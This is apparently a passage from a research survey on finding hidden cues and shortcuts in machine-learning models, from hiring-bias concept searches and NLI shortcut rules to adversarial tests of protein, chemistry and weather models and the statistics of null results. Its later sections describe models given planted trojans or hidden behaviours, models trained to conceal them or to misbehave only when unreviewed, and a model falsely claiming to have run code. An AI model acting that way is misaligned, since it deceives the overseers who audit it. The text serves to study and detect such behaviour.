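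The sizes of the effects are less certain. A search that stops as soon as an effect looks strong will often stop when chance has inflated the estimate. Arcuschin and colleagues reran nine hiring concepts on Gemma 3 12B, with three new sets of edits and no early stopping. The four concepts that the search had reported raised acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the five it had not reported. So the reported cues are probably real, but not necessarily the strongest.

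### When a pattern in the data is not a cue for the model

UNMASK, the search by Ravuru and Srivastava described in the first section, starts from the training data. GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches of 40 and proposed 625 rules written as code. The researchers removed duplicates and rules with faulty code, which left 172. They then tested which rules predict a label, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and kept the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

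The strength of a pattern is its odds ratio. The rule mentioned earlier covers pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of these pairs, 83% are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction are about 5 to 1. Among the other pairs the odds are about 1 to 2, which makes the ratio 10, the highest of the ten patterns.

Learning such a pattern may still not help a model. This one occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so learning it would hardly improve accuracy. The pairs that fit it also contain a negation in the hypothesis, so a model that has learned the negation cue gains little from the longer rule.

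Ravuru and Srivastava checked whether the model still gave a pattern's usual label unusually often on pairs that contained the pattern but where that label was wrong. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten rules. This doesn't establish that the models relied on the patterns either, because pairs with a pattern differ from pairs without it in many other ways, and any of those differences could be responsible.

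A paired test removes most of them by comparing each sentence pair with a rewritten copy that has the same right answer but no longer fits the rule. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a rule as confirmed if the model's probability for the associated label fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was statistically significant. For BERT, the probability of "entailment" fell by 15 points when the rewrite removed an overlap of more than two words. The test confirmed nine cues for BERT and six of those for RoBERTa, and the other three all pointed to contradiction. Both models had trained on the same data, so examining the dataset could not have revealed this difference.

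The evidence that neither model uses the rule with the odds ratio of 10 is weak. Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 usable pairs, which gave them about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than the 6.7 points for a rule that passed with 75 pairs, so the result for BERT is better described as inconclusive.

The nine rules probably represent about half as many separate cues. When several rules applied to one pair, the rewrite usually removed their cues together, and each rule got credit for the whole effect. One of the nine requires "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, so every pair that fits it also fits the plain negation rule. Three others are versions of word overlap.

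Film reviews show the difference between correlation and use most clearly. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten rules in each of two review datasets, almost all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five rules on one dataset and eight on the other had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average changes were 0.3 and 0.7 points. The model may still use sentiment words. The rewrite had to keep the review's sentiment, so it could replace "terrible" with another complaint, and long reviews contain plenty of other evidence. The test shows that the model doesn't depend on those particular words when the meaning stays the same. That is the right thing to test when looking for shortcuts, although the test would miss a word that matters only when its substitutes are missing.

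### The price of a longer list

Testing more concepts makes a search more likely to find an unsuspected cue, but also more likely to produce false alarms. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, testing 3,000 concepts with no real effect would produce about 150 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of concepts, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.

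A stricter threshold requires more inputs. For a paired yes-or-no test, the number of pairs needed per concept is approximately

*n* = *D*(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/Δ²

where *D* is the share of pairs that flip, Δ is the effect to detect, *z*₁ depends on the threshold and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. The table uses the numbers from the Spanish example, with flips on 10% of pairs and an effect of 4 points.

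| | 30 concepts | 3,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each concept | 0.00167 | 0.0000167 |
| *z*₁ | 3.14 | 4.31 |
| Pairs per concept | about 990 | about 1,660 |
| Pairs in all | about 30,000 | about 5 million |

The long list has 100 times as many concepts, and each concept needs about 1.7 times as many pairs, so the search needs about 167 times as many tests. The 70-to-30 split from the example, which has a p-value of 0.00006, would count as a discovery on the short list but not on the long one.

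At the average prices that Arcuschin and colleagues paid, testing the short list would cost about $130 per model and testing the long one about $22,000, which a large developer could afford. The supply of inputs may be a harder limit than money, since the hiring task had only 1,336 résumés and testing the long list requires 1,660. With too few résumés, real effects of this size would go unreported more often, whatever the budget.

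Arcuschin and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested 281 concepts on an older model, Gemma-2-9B. Presenting a loan applicant as a woman raised approval by 2.2 points, with a p-value of 0.003. That would have been significant if they had tested only 16 concepts, but the threshold for 281 is 0.00018. They correctly report that no demographic effect was significant, but this is little evidence about whether the model has one. The one financial concept they count as significant has a listed p-value of 0.001, which doesn't meet the threshold either.

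Duplicate concepts add tests without widening the range of cues covered. The hiring results include gender in six different wordings, and each wording makes the threshold stricter for all the other concepts. Early stopping, by contrast, saved Arcuschin and colleagues about a third of their costs.

Ravuru and Srivastava reduced the burden of testing many rules in two other ways. They filtered rules by correlation using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the discoveries instead of the chance of having any. Its threshold loosens as more rules are found to predict a label. In their search the threshold was 0.004, about 40 times the Bonferroni threshold for the same 516 combinations of rule and label. Running a rule on the data takes very little computation, so they ran the more demanding paired tests on only the ten best rules.

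That second saving depends on having labelled data that resembles the model's training data, which testers of a deployed language model usually lack. Arcuschin and colleagues would not have learned to look at Spanish from any set of labelled résumés.

### What the proposer leaves out

A language model proposes a broader list of cues than simple statistics would. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of certain groups are a known shortcut. Ranking single words by their link to the label produced ten insults and none of the eight groups that the dataset's makers track. The language model's rules covered six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female", and included other patterns, such as frequent use of "you". BERT and RoBERTa both depended on all ten rules, at least when the rewrites removed overlapping rules together.

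The proposer's instructions still guide it towards certain cues. Arcuschin and colleagues asked it what a malicious or biased person might pick up on, and told it to pay special attention to protected attributes. This is a sensible way to find prejudices that a model shares with people, which are most of what they found, but a poor way to find cues that would never occur to a person. The instructions for UNMASK give word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule may check. Both appeared among the ten patterns, so their rediscovery is weaker evidence of open-ended search than it first seems.

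The cues the proposer suggests also depend on the examples it is given. If 2% of applications share an unusual property, a random sample of 30 will contain none of them about 55% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues spread their sample across clusters, which should help with large groups but not with rare details. Their results also varied between runs, so a single run can easily miss a cue that another would find. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender effect every time, English proficiency and formal tone four times, and minority ethnicity only twice.

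A natural check is to repeat the search with a different proposer, but agreement between proposers is hard to interpret. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, eight of the top ten rules were similar. This may be because those rules describe the main patterns in MNLI, or because both models were trained on the same papers about it.

Writing a cue as code makes it precise, but the code may not match its description. One rule confirmed on both models is described as "contradictory absolute terms", but its code returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". A premise with "never" and a hypothesis with no absolute word would count. A tester who read only the description would therefore report a contradiction between absolute terms, when the confirmed cue is closer to plain negation.

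Cues described in ordinary language can cover more properties, including formality, but testing one requires changing that property and nothing else. Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 42% of their concepts, and 65% of those in hiring, because the edits failed this check. Making an applicant look older also gave them a longer career, making a résumé longer added achievements, and replacing an elite university with a community college often changed the level of the degree. The search proposed age, length and prestige, which are all obvious things to test in hiring, but those versions were never given to the model, so the results don't show whether it uses them.

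Neither method is likely to propose "championship" as a reason to reject an entailment. The vocabulary search of Wallace and colleagues found it because it considers every word, whether or not the word makes sense as a reason. Nobody knows how many such cues a proposer misses. To estimate the number, testers would have to plant cues by deliberately training them into a model, and choose those cues without using the proposer.

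## Searching scientific models where people cannot judge the answer

The searches described so far could rely on human judgement, because a person can tell whether an altered photograph still shows a cat or a rewritten sentence still means the same thing. But nobody can tell just by looking how a protein will fold after five of its several hundred amino acids are changed, or how a slightly warmer patch of air near the Azores will affect a storm in France 36 hours later.

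Researchers who search scientific models therefore use theory from their field to decide which inputs count as similar and what the right output is. An image search would instead use pixel distance to measure similarity and people to judge the output. Each rule taken from theory is a hypothesis about nature, so when a search finds an apparent failure, either the model or the hypothesis may be wrong.

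### Small changes to a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional structure. Neural networks such as AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold predict the structure from the amino-acid sequence. In *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) looked for small changes to a sequence that greatly alter the structure RoseTTAFold predicts.

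They measured the size of a change with BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in matching stretches of different proteins. The distance from a sequence *S* to an altered sequence *S*′ is

*D*(*S*, *S*′) = Σ [*B*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) − *B*(*s*ᵢ, *s*′ᵢ)]

where *B* is the score in the table and the sum runs over all positions in the chain. Replacing isoleucine with valine, a common substitution in nature, costs 4 − 3 = 1. Replacing tryptophan with glycine costs 11 − (−2) = 13. The search could spend at most 20. A substitution costs the same wherever it occurs, although one in the tightly packed core of a protein will usually matter more than one on a loose end.

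Measuring the change in the output also took some knowledge of proteins. When the search compared the coordinates of the two structures directly, it sometimes mostly just rotated or shifted the protein. For one yeast protein, the structures it found differed by only 0.165 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) after alignment. When the search used the distances between pairs of amino acids, which rotation doesn't affect, the difference was 6.87 Å.

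Across ten proteins, the search moved the predicted structure by between 0.12 and 34.16 Å, but none of the large changes were to predictions known to be accurate. Jha and colleagues list the error of the original prediction for eight of the proteins. Two of these predictions were accurate to within 1.3 Å, and the search moved them by only 0.12 and 0.73 Å. The other six were already wrong by 4 to 37 Å.

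Jha and colleagues use this pattern well. Across eight proteins, the distance the search moved a prediction correlated with the prediction's error (0.917), so predictions that move easily are less trustworthy. Eight proteins are weak evidence, though, and leaving out the most extreme one lowers the correlation to 0.77.

*On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) tests AlphaFold with the same limit of 20 and at most five substitutions. The structures before and after the changes were on average about 34% similar, where 100% is a perfect match. The paper also proves that finding the smallest change that fools such a network is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

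Both papers assume that similar sequences fold alike, and neither establishes how the altered proteins fold. The assumption is well supported for natural proteins. Jha and colleagues cite a finding that proteins with half their amino acids in common align to within about 1 Å. But evolution removes many of the changes that ruin a natural protein's fold, and sequences invented by a search have not gone through that selection. Jha and colleagues also acknowledge rare cases in nature where a small change alters the entire fold.

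Relying on a rule with rare exceptions is risky when searching for extreme predictions, because the search can favor the exceptions. If a network has learned something true about folding, pushing its prediction as far as possible will tend to produce sequences that really do fold differently. Bartoldson and colleagues had the same problem with their most robust photograph classifier, where some attacks changed what people saw.

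### Changes that should have mattered

Newer models, called co-folding models, predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule that binds to it, known as a ligand. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models. They deliberately chose the input changes themselves rather than searching for them. Each change should have driven the ligand out of its binding pocket, and they checked whether the models predicted this.

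Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP. They tried three replacements for the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP: glycine, which has almost no side chain; phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket; and amino acids of contrasting size and polarity. All four models still placed the ATP in the pocket after the glycine change. Two placed it entirely inside even when phenylalanine should have filled the space, and several predicted structures contained overlapping atoms.

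Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. With the unaltered proteins, 78% of its more confident predictions placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position. After the three kinds of change, 42% to 52% still placed it within 2 Å of that original position.

A search like the one by Jha and colleagues would have missed this fault. The glycine change to CDK2 measures 75 on the BLOSUM62 scale, almost four times the search's limit. Raising the limit wouldn't help, because the search looks for predictions that change too much, while the fault here is that they change too little. These altered inputs are the molecular counterpart of the invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues made from handwritten digits.

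Masters and colleagues judged the predictions first by what they expected from physics and then by simulation. The simulation follows the atoms as the ligand moves in and out of the pocket, and estimates the probability that the ligand is bound.

| Protein and ligand | Probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% |
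| Pocket changed to contrasting amino acids | 0% |
| Glucose dehydrogenase with glucose, unaltered | 91% |
| One methyl group added to the glucose | 81% |
| Two methyl groups added | 6% |
| Three or more added | 0% |

The zeros confirm that several predictions were badly wrong. But the simulation also contradicts some of the expectations. ATP often stays in the glycine pocket, apparently because it still touches the protein's backbone, so a prediction that leaves it there is defensible. With glucose, Masters and colleagues say the model Chai-1 responded as expected, because it moved the sugar out as soon as they added one methyl group. But the sugar usually stays in their own simulation, so the three models that barely moved it were closer to the truth.

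The simulation is also an approximation, and the published probabilities cover only two proteins. The verdict on the 285 pairs still depends on expectation, and the glycine result is a reason to trust expectation less for that kind of change.

Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the models' behaviour. Most co-folding models look up related sequences and known structures before making a prediction. Changing a few amino acids in the pocket will probably return the same ones, so much of the model's input stays the same. If so, the protein's overall resemblance to known proteins is a cue that can outweigh the chemistry of the pocket. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a recent benchmark, reports that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data, which fits this explanation.

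### Calculating the right answer afresh

In chemistry, a tester can sometimes compute the right answer for an altered input instead of assuming it. A neural-network potential takes the positions of a group of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them. Any movement of an atom changes the true energy, so there is no fixed right answer for an adversarial example to preserve. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, designed a search that doesn't need one:

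1. They trained a committee of five networks on the same task, with different starting weights or different parts of the data.
2. They started from a known arrangement of atoms and followed a gradient towards arrangements that were physically likely but on which the networks disagreed.
3. They calculated the energy and forces of each arrangement with an established method outside the networks.
4. They added the results to the training data, retrained the networks and searched again.

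In step 2, the search maximises

*p*(*X*) · σ²(*X*), where *p*(*X*) is proportional to exp(−*E*(*X*)/*kT*)

Here σ² is the networks' disagreement about the forces on arrangement *X*, *E* is their average prediction of its energy, and *kT* is the temperature in units of energy. The exponential comes from statistical physics, in which high-energy arrangements are rare. It replaces a norm ball, so atoms may move far as long as the energy stays low.

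The temperature sets how strictly the search applies this rule. For ammonia, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set *kT* to 20 kilocalories per mole, or roughly 10,000 kelvin, so the search only loosely favors physically likely arrangements. At this setting, an arrangement 100 kilocalories per mole above the lowest energy needs about 55 times as much disagreement between the networks to score the same as one 20 kilocalories per mole above it. The researchers chose this value so that the networks' disagreement, rather than the temperature, would limit the search.

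An ammonia molecule can turn inside out like an umbrella, with its nitrogen atom passing between the three hydrogens. The first committee, trained on 78 arrangements near the resting shape, put the energy barrier to this movement about 1 kilocalorie per mole too low. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues ran the search, then used density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, to calculate the energies of the 30 arrangements it found. After retraining, the error was below 0.25 kilocalories per mole, although the search had used no information about this movement. None of the first committee's simulations of moving molecules stayed physically plausible, compared with 83% of the third committee's and 63% of those from a committee trained on random distortions.

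These results are more convincing than those of the protein searches because the fresh calculation measures the model's error directly. But the calculation is only as accurate as the theory behind it. For a larger molecule, alanine dipeptide, the calculation used the same simplified formula for atomic forces that had produced the training data, so the test could not reveal faults in the formula.

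The oracle also checks only the arrangements that the search sends to it. All five networks use a cutoff of 5 Å, beyond which one atom has no direct effect on another. They would therefore all predict no force between two molecules 6 Å apart with nothing in between. A search for disagreement steers away from arrangements like this, where the networks agree, so it tends to miss any shortcut that they have all learned. One remedy would be to use some of the calculations to check likely arrangements on which the networks agree.

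Even with an oracle, someone has to choose which movements the search tries. Shifting each atom separately is a poor way to rotate part of a molecule around a bond, so Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues had the search directly vary two bond rotations in alanine dipeptide. They also discarded arrangements with extremely high energies, where the networks remained unreliable.

### Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one

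A weather forecast should change when its starting conditions change, so sensitivity alone is not a fault in an AI model, but the model should be sensitive to the same things as the atmosphere. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) examined whether this holds for cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010.

Their model, SFNO, predicts the weather six hours ahead. They ran it for six steps, using each output as the next input, to reach 36 hours, and calculated the average energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay. They then computed the gradient of that average with respect to the starting conditions, which consist of 73 variables on a worldwide grid. They compared their results with an earlier study of the same storm, which had computed similar gradients with an adjoint, a linearised physics-based model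 run backwards.

The two sets of gradients had very similar shapes, and both highlighted a narrow filament of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. To test the gradients, Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the starting conditions in the direction they indicated, by amounts comparable to ordinary measurement errors. This raised the wind energy by up to 70 m²/s² in a storm where it reached about 200 m²/s², and the opposite change lowered it by about as much. The same perturbation applied 20 degrees farther west had almost no effect on the wind energy.

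Two results did not fit the physics. The forecast was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason. It also depended heavily on geopotential, which is roughly the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, and they found the same dependence in forecasts of two typhoons. Both results are good candidates for unsuspected cues, and the search found them because the gradient measures sensitivity to every input at once.

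Neither is a confirmed fault. The lack of a known reason for the upper-level link doesn't prove that it is false, as Buckner argued about patterns that seem contrived to people. The geopotential result is hard to judge because the physics-based model derives geopotential from other variables, so it has no separate geopotential gradient to compare with the AI model's. In the real atmosphere, the height of a pressure surface depends largely on the temperature of the air below it, but the AI model's gradient is computed as if each could change alone. The comparison was also made by eye, and the models had different variables, grids and starting data. A stronger test would be to make the suspicious change in a physics-based model and check whether the storm responds.

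In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) searched for the starting errors that would most change the AI model FuXi's five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones. They used projected gradients, much as PGD does. They then put these errors into WRF, a physics-based model. The errors grew faster than random ones in both models, which is good evidence that FuXi's worst cases are not just quirks of a neural network.

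But Pu and colleagues had excluded moisture from the search because AI models handle it poorly, and surface conditions because the models may represent them incompletely. These exclusions make sense for studying storms, but they remove the inputs most likely to expose a fault in a test of the model. Excluding moisture would also have ruled out the moist filament that mattered most for Xynthia.

### How the norm changes the worst starting error

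Wind and temperature have no common unit, so a search that limits the size of a starting error needs an exchange rate between them. Physics offers one in the form of energy. Leaving out a term for surface pressure, the measure that Pu and colleagues used is the total over the region of

½ [*u*² + *v*² + (*c*/*T*₀) *T*²]

where *u* and *v* are the changes in wind, *T* is the change in temperature, *c* is the heat capacity of air and *T*₀ is a reference temperature. With their constants, a change of 1 kelvin counts as much as a change of 1.9 metres per second.

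Energy is a natural choice of norm, but not the only one. Palmer and colleagues (1998), in *Singular Vectors, Metrics, and Adaptive Observations*, studied singular vectors, the starting errors that grow fastest in a linearised model. Diaconescu and Laprise (2012), in *Singular vectors in atmospheric sciences*, summarise how changing the norm affected these errors in one of Palmer and colleagues' cases, from December 1994. With energy, the fastest-growing errors were of intermediate size. With a norm based on the rotation of the air, they were large and lay at upper and lower levels. With a norm based on the pattern of flow, they were small and lay in the lower and middle atmosphere. By the end of the forecast, the errors from the different norms looked much more alike.

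For example, suppose a toy forecast's final error is 4*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the starting errors in temperature and wind. The search may use any pair of values within the limit.

| Limit on the starting error | Worst temperature error | Worst wind error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.00 |
| *a*² + 16*b*² ≤ 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 4.07 |
| 16*a*² + *b*² ≤ 1 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 3.16 |

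A researcher using the second limit would blame temperature, and one using the third would blame wind, although the forecast is the same and goes wrong in the same way. This is the problem with distances described earlier in the report, and it arises here even though distances in this field have a physical meaning.

Palmer and colleagues argued that the purpose of the calculation determines the right norm, so in principle there is no freedom in choosing it. If the purpose is to find where extra measurements would improve a forecast, the norm should reflect which errors are likely in the starting data, and energy is a reasonable first approximation. An energy limit suits a search for measurement errors that would spoil a forecast, but not necessarily a search for unsuspected cues, because an input can be a false cue even if instruments measure it almost perfectly.

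A search also depends on choices other than the norm, such as which variables to perturb and by how much. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) searched the AI model Pangu-Weather without gradients, by repeatedly running perturbed forecasts and combining the results. They used an energy norm, perturbed only wind and temperature, and set the size of the perturbations in advance. Random noise shrank immediately and took about four days to regain its original size, while the perturbations from the search grew from the start.

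Some searches use general signs of plausibility instead of physical theory. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) required perturbations of weather data to be smooth, confined to a small area and limited to a few variables. These conditions exclude obvious noise, but a smooth change to the wind alone can still upset its balance with the pressure. Limiting the number of variables may make this imbalance more likely, since a realistic disturbance usually changes several together.

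### What the searches assumed and found

Most of these studies measured something their designers already had in mind. The gradients for Xynthia are the clearest exception, and they came from the study that let the most inputs vary.

| Study | Search space | Judge | Assumption brought in | Learned without being suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Amino-acid substitutions within a BLOSUM62 distance of 20 | The prediction for the original protein | Similar sequences fold alike | No specific cue; the search showed which predictions move easily |
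| Masters and colleagues | Hand-picked changes to pockets and ligands | Physical expectation, then simulation | A ligand leaves when it loses its main contacts | ATP often stays in a pocket stripped of side chains |
| Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues | Arrangements of atoms with low predicted energy | A fresh calculation of energy and forces | Networks disagree where they are wrong | No shared cue; the search found gaps in the training data |
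| Baño-Medina and colleagues | Small changes to any of 73 weather variables | Gradients from a physics-based model | The physics-based model responds as the atmosphere does | Heavy reliance on geopotential and an unexplained link to the upper atmosphere |
| Pu and colleagues | Changes to wind and temperature within an energy limit | A physics-based forecast | Moisture and surface conditions are not needed | No false cue; distant weather systems mattered more for long forecasts |

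## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a tester changes one property of an input, keeps everything else the same and sees the model's output change, then the model uses that property as a cue, regardless of how the tester chose the search space. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The model may use no hidden cue, it may use one that no perturbation in the search space changes, or the search may have missed a perturbation that does. The result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any hidden cue the model used.

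### How much a miss should lower suspicion

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model uses a hidden shortcut. Call this chance *p*, and let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds the shortcut if the model uses it. By Bayes' rule,

chance after a miss = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If 300 of 1,000 models like this one use a shortcut, a search with a detection rate of 60% exposes 180 of them and misses the other 120. It also finds nothing in the 700 models without a shortcut. So 120 of the 820 models that pass, or about 15%, use a shortcut.

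| Search | Detection rate | Chance of a shortcut after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of such shortcuts | 95% | 2.1% |
| Finds 60%, run twice with independent misses | 84% | 6.4% |
| Finds 60% | 60% | 14.6% |
| Finds everything in its space, but the space covers only half of such shortcuts | 50% | 17.6% |
| Cannot reach the shortcut | 0% | 30% |

The last row describes a norm-ball search on a robust model that identifies cows by the colour of the grass. If the tester restarts the search 1,000 times and finds nothing, they should be exactly as suspicious as before. The row above it shows that a perfect search of a narrow space can provide less evidence than a mediocre search of a wide one.

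Repeating a search helps only if the runs miss different things. Minority ethnicity turned up in two of the five loan searches by Arcuschin and colleagues, so more runs would make missing such a cue less likely, but they would not help with a property that the proposer never suggests.

The formula also assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. If it raises one on a share *f* of clean models, the term 1 − *p* becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). With a detection rate of 60% and false alarms on 20% of clean models, the chance that a cue is present after a search finds nothing is 17.6% instead of 14.6%. If *f* equals the detection rate *d*, finding nothing does not change the probability that a cue is present.

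Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure to provoke harm then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the procedure instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, the same failure divides the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a procedure's failures informative. Kaur adds that a hundred attempts, each chosen in light of the one before, count as a single trial.

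### Measuring the detection rate

Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting cues in copies of a model and checking whether the search finds them. A sound version would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide what kind of cue a miss is supposed to rule out, and choose examples without consulting the search method.
2. Train each cue into a copy of the model, at several strengths, and keep some copies without any planted cue.
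3. Check that each planted cue really changes the output.
4. Give the copies to someone who doesn't know what they contain, with the same time and computing power as the real search.
5. Count the share of planted cues found and the share of clean copies that produced a false alarm.

Testing a search on a handful of planted cues gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If the search finds 12 out of 12, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is above about 78%. If the tester then suspects, with 30% probability, that a model relies on an unanticipated cue, and the search finds nothing, that probability could still be as high as 9%. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 finds out of 59.

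In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early benchmark of this kind, planting 12 cues in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Security researchers call such a planted link a trojan and the property that activates it a trigger.

| Type | Triggers | How the researchers planted it | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted a small picture onto 1 in 3,000 training images and changed the label | 92–98% |
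| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in that texture and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images, chosen because they already contained the object | 31–43% |

The classifier often labeled a photograph containing a fork as a "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class. Wood grain, for example, made the classifier label a ladle as a capuchin monkey but did not affect how it labeled other objects. The classifier's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and an ordinary test would not have traced that drop to any trigger.

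Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. They made the task easy by supplying images that already contained a patch trigger, then compared the highlighted area with the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

They then tried nine methods that need no images containing the trigger. Seven already existed: a tool for reconstructing trojans, four ways of generating images that strongly activate parts of the network, a search for adversarial patches, and a search for such patches in the latent space of an image generator. The two new methods extended the last of these. One trained the generator to produce many patches at once, and the other searched for natural images that the classifier represented similarly to the generated patches.

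For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. The latent-space search, its two extensions and one of the four image-generation methods did best. They helped with some patches and natural features, in ways that were hard to predict, but no method succeeded with the style triggers. Showing people all the images together gave the highest average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

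If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% means that about 43% did recognise it. If a search with that detection rate found nothing, it would lower a 30% suspicion only to about 20%. The drop would be smaller for a real tester, who has no list of eight options. For a cue like the jaguar texture, the suspicion would barely change. A detection rate averaged over all 12 triggers hides the differences between types, so testers should report it separately for each type.

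### Hidden behaviours in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent counterpart for language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with documents describing it, and used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

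The last column uses those success rates for a model with a 30% chance of having a hidden behaviour, assuming a tester checks all ten guesses and confirms none.

| Models and tools | Behaviours found | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 15.3% |
| Trained on documents, weaker concealment, best tool | 86.6% | 5.4% |
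| Trained on conversations, stronger concealment, average over tools | 22.2% | 25.0% |

The same kind of investigation can be fairly reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how the model acquired the behaviour, and a tester of a deployed model usually doesn't know which row applies. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more, but the rows differ enough that any single figure calls for caution.

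Tools also helped the agent with some behaviours and hindered it with others. Summaries from an automated auditor called Petri raised the agent's successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on models that defer to mistaken users. But they lowered its successes from 60 to 37 on models that secretly favour animal welfare, partly because the agent spent its time on Petri's suggestions.

Many of these behaviours, such as constant flattery, don't depend on a particular cue. One that does is giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour through ordinary chat. When a tool had the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the cue to the agent without anyone having suspected it. This method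 may work best on models whose recent training consisted largely of such material.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, along with five controls that behaved well throughout. Ten standard attacks produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. Failing to elicit bad behaviour with those attacks would therefore have been no evidence that a model was safe.

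An alternative is to train the model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should learn it faster than one that doesn't. When training updated 5% of the parameters, all five models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs claims to have run code that it could not have run, but only a very large search had found prompts that cause this. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. For two behaviours that the large search had not found, it produced none of the effect. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires the tester to name the behaviour, though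 not the cue that triggers it.

### Why planted cues may be easier to find

A detection rate from planted cues applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Casper and colleagues suspect that planted cues are easier to find, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about their own models, citing a finding by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) that training on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representation (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). A cue learned from millions of varied examples may not leave such a concentrated trace.

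Researchers also tend to plant cues they can describe. Casper and colleagues picked objects that the general public would recognise, which suited their test of whether people could name the cues. Natural cues include patterns that nobody has a name for, such as the faint ones behind the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. One way to include such cues in a test would be to plant randomly generated patterns.

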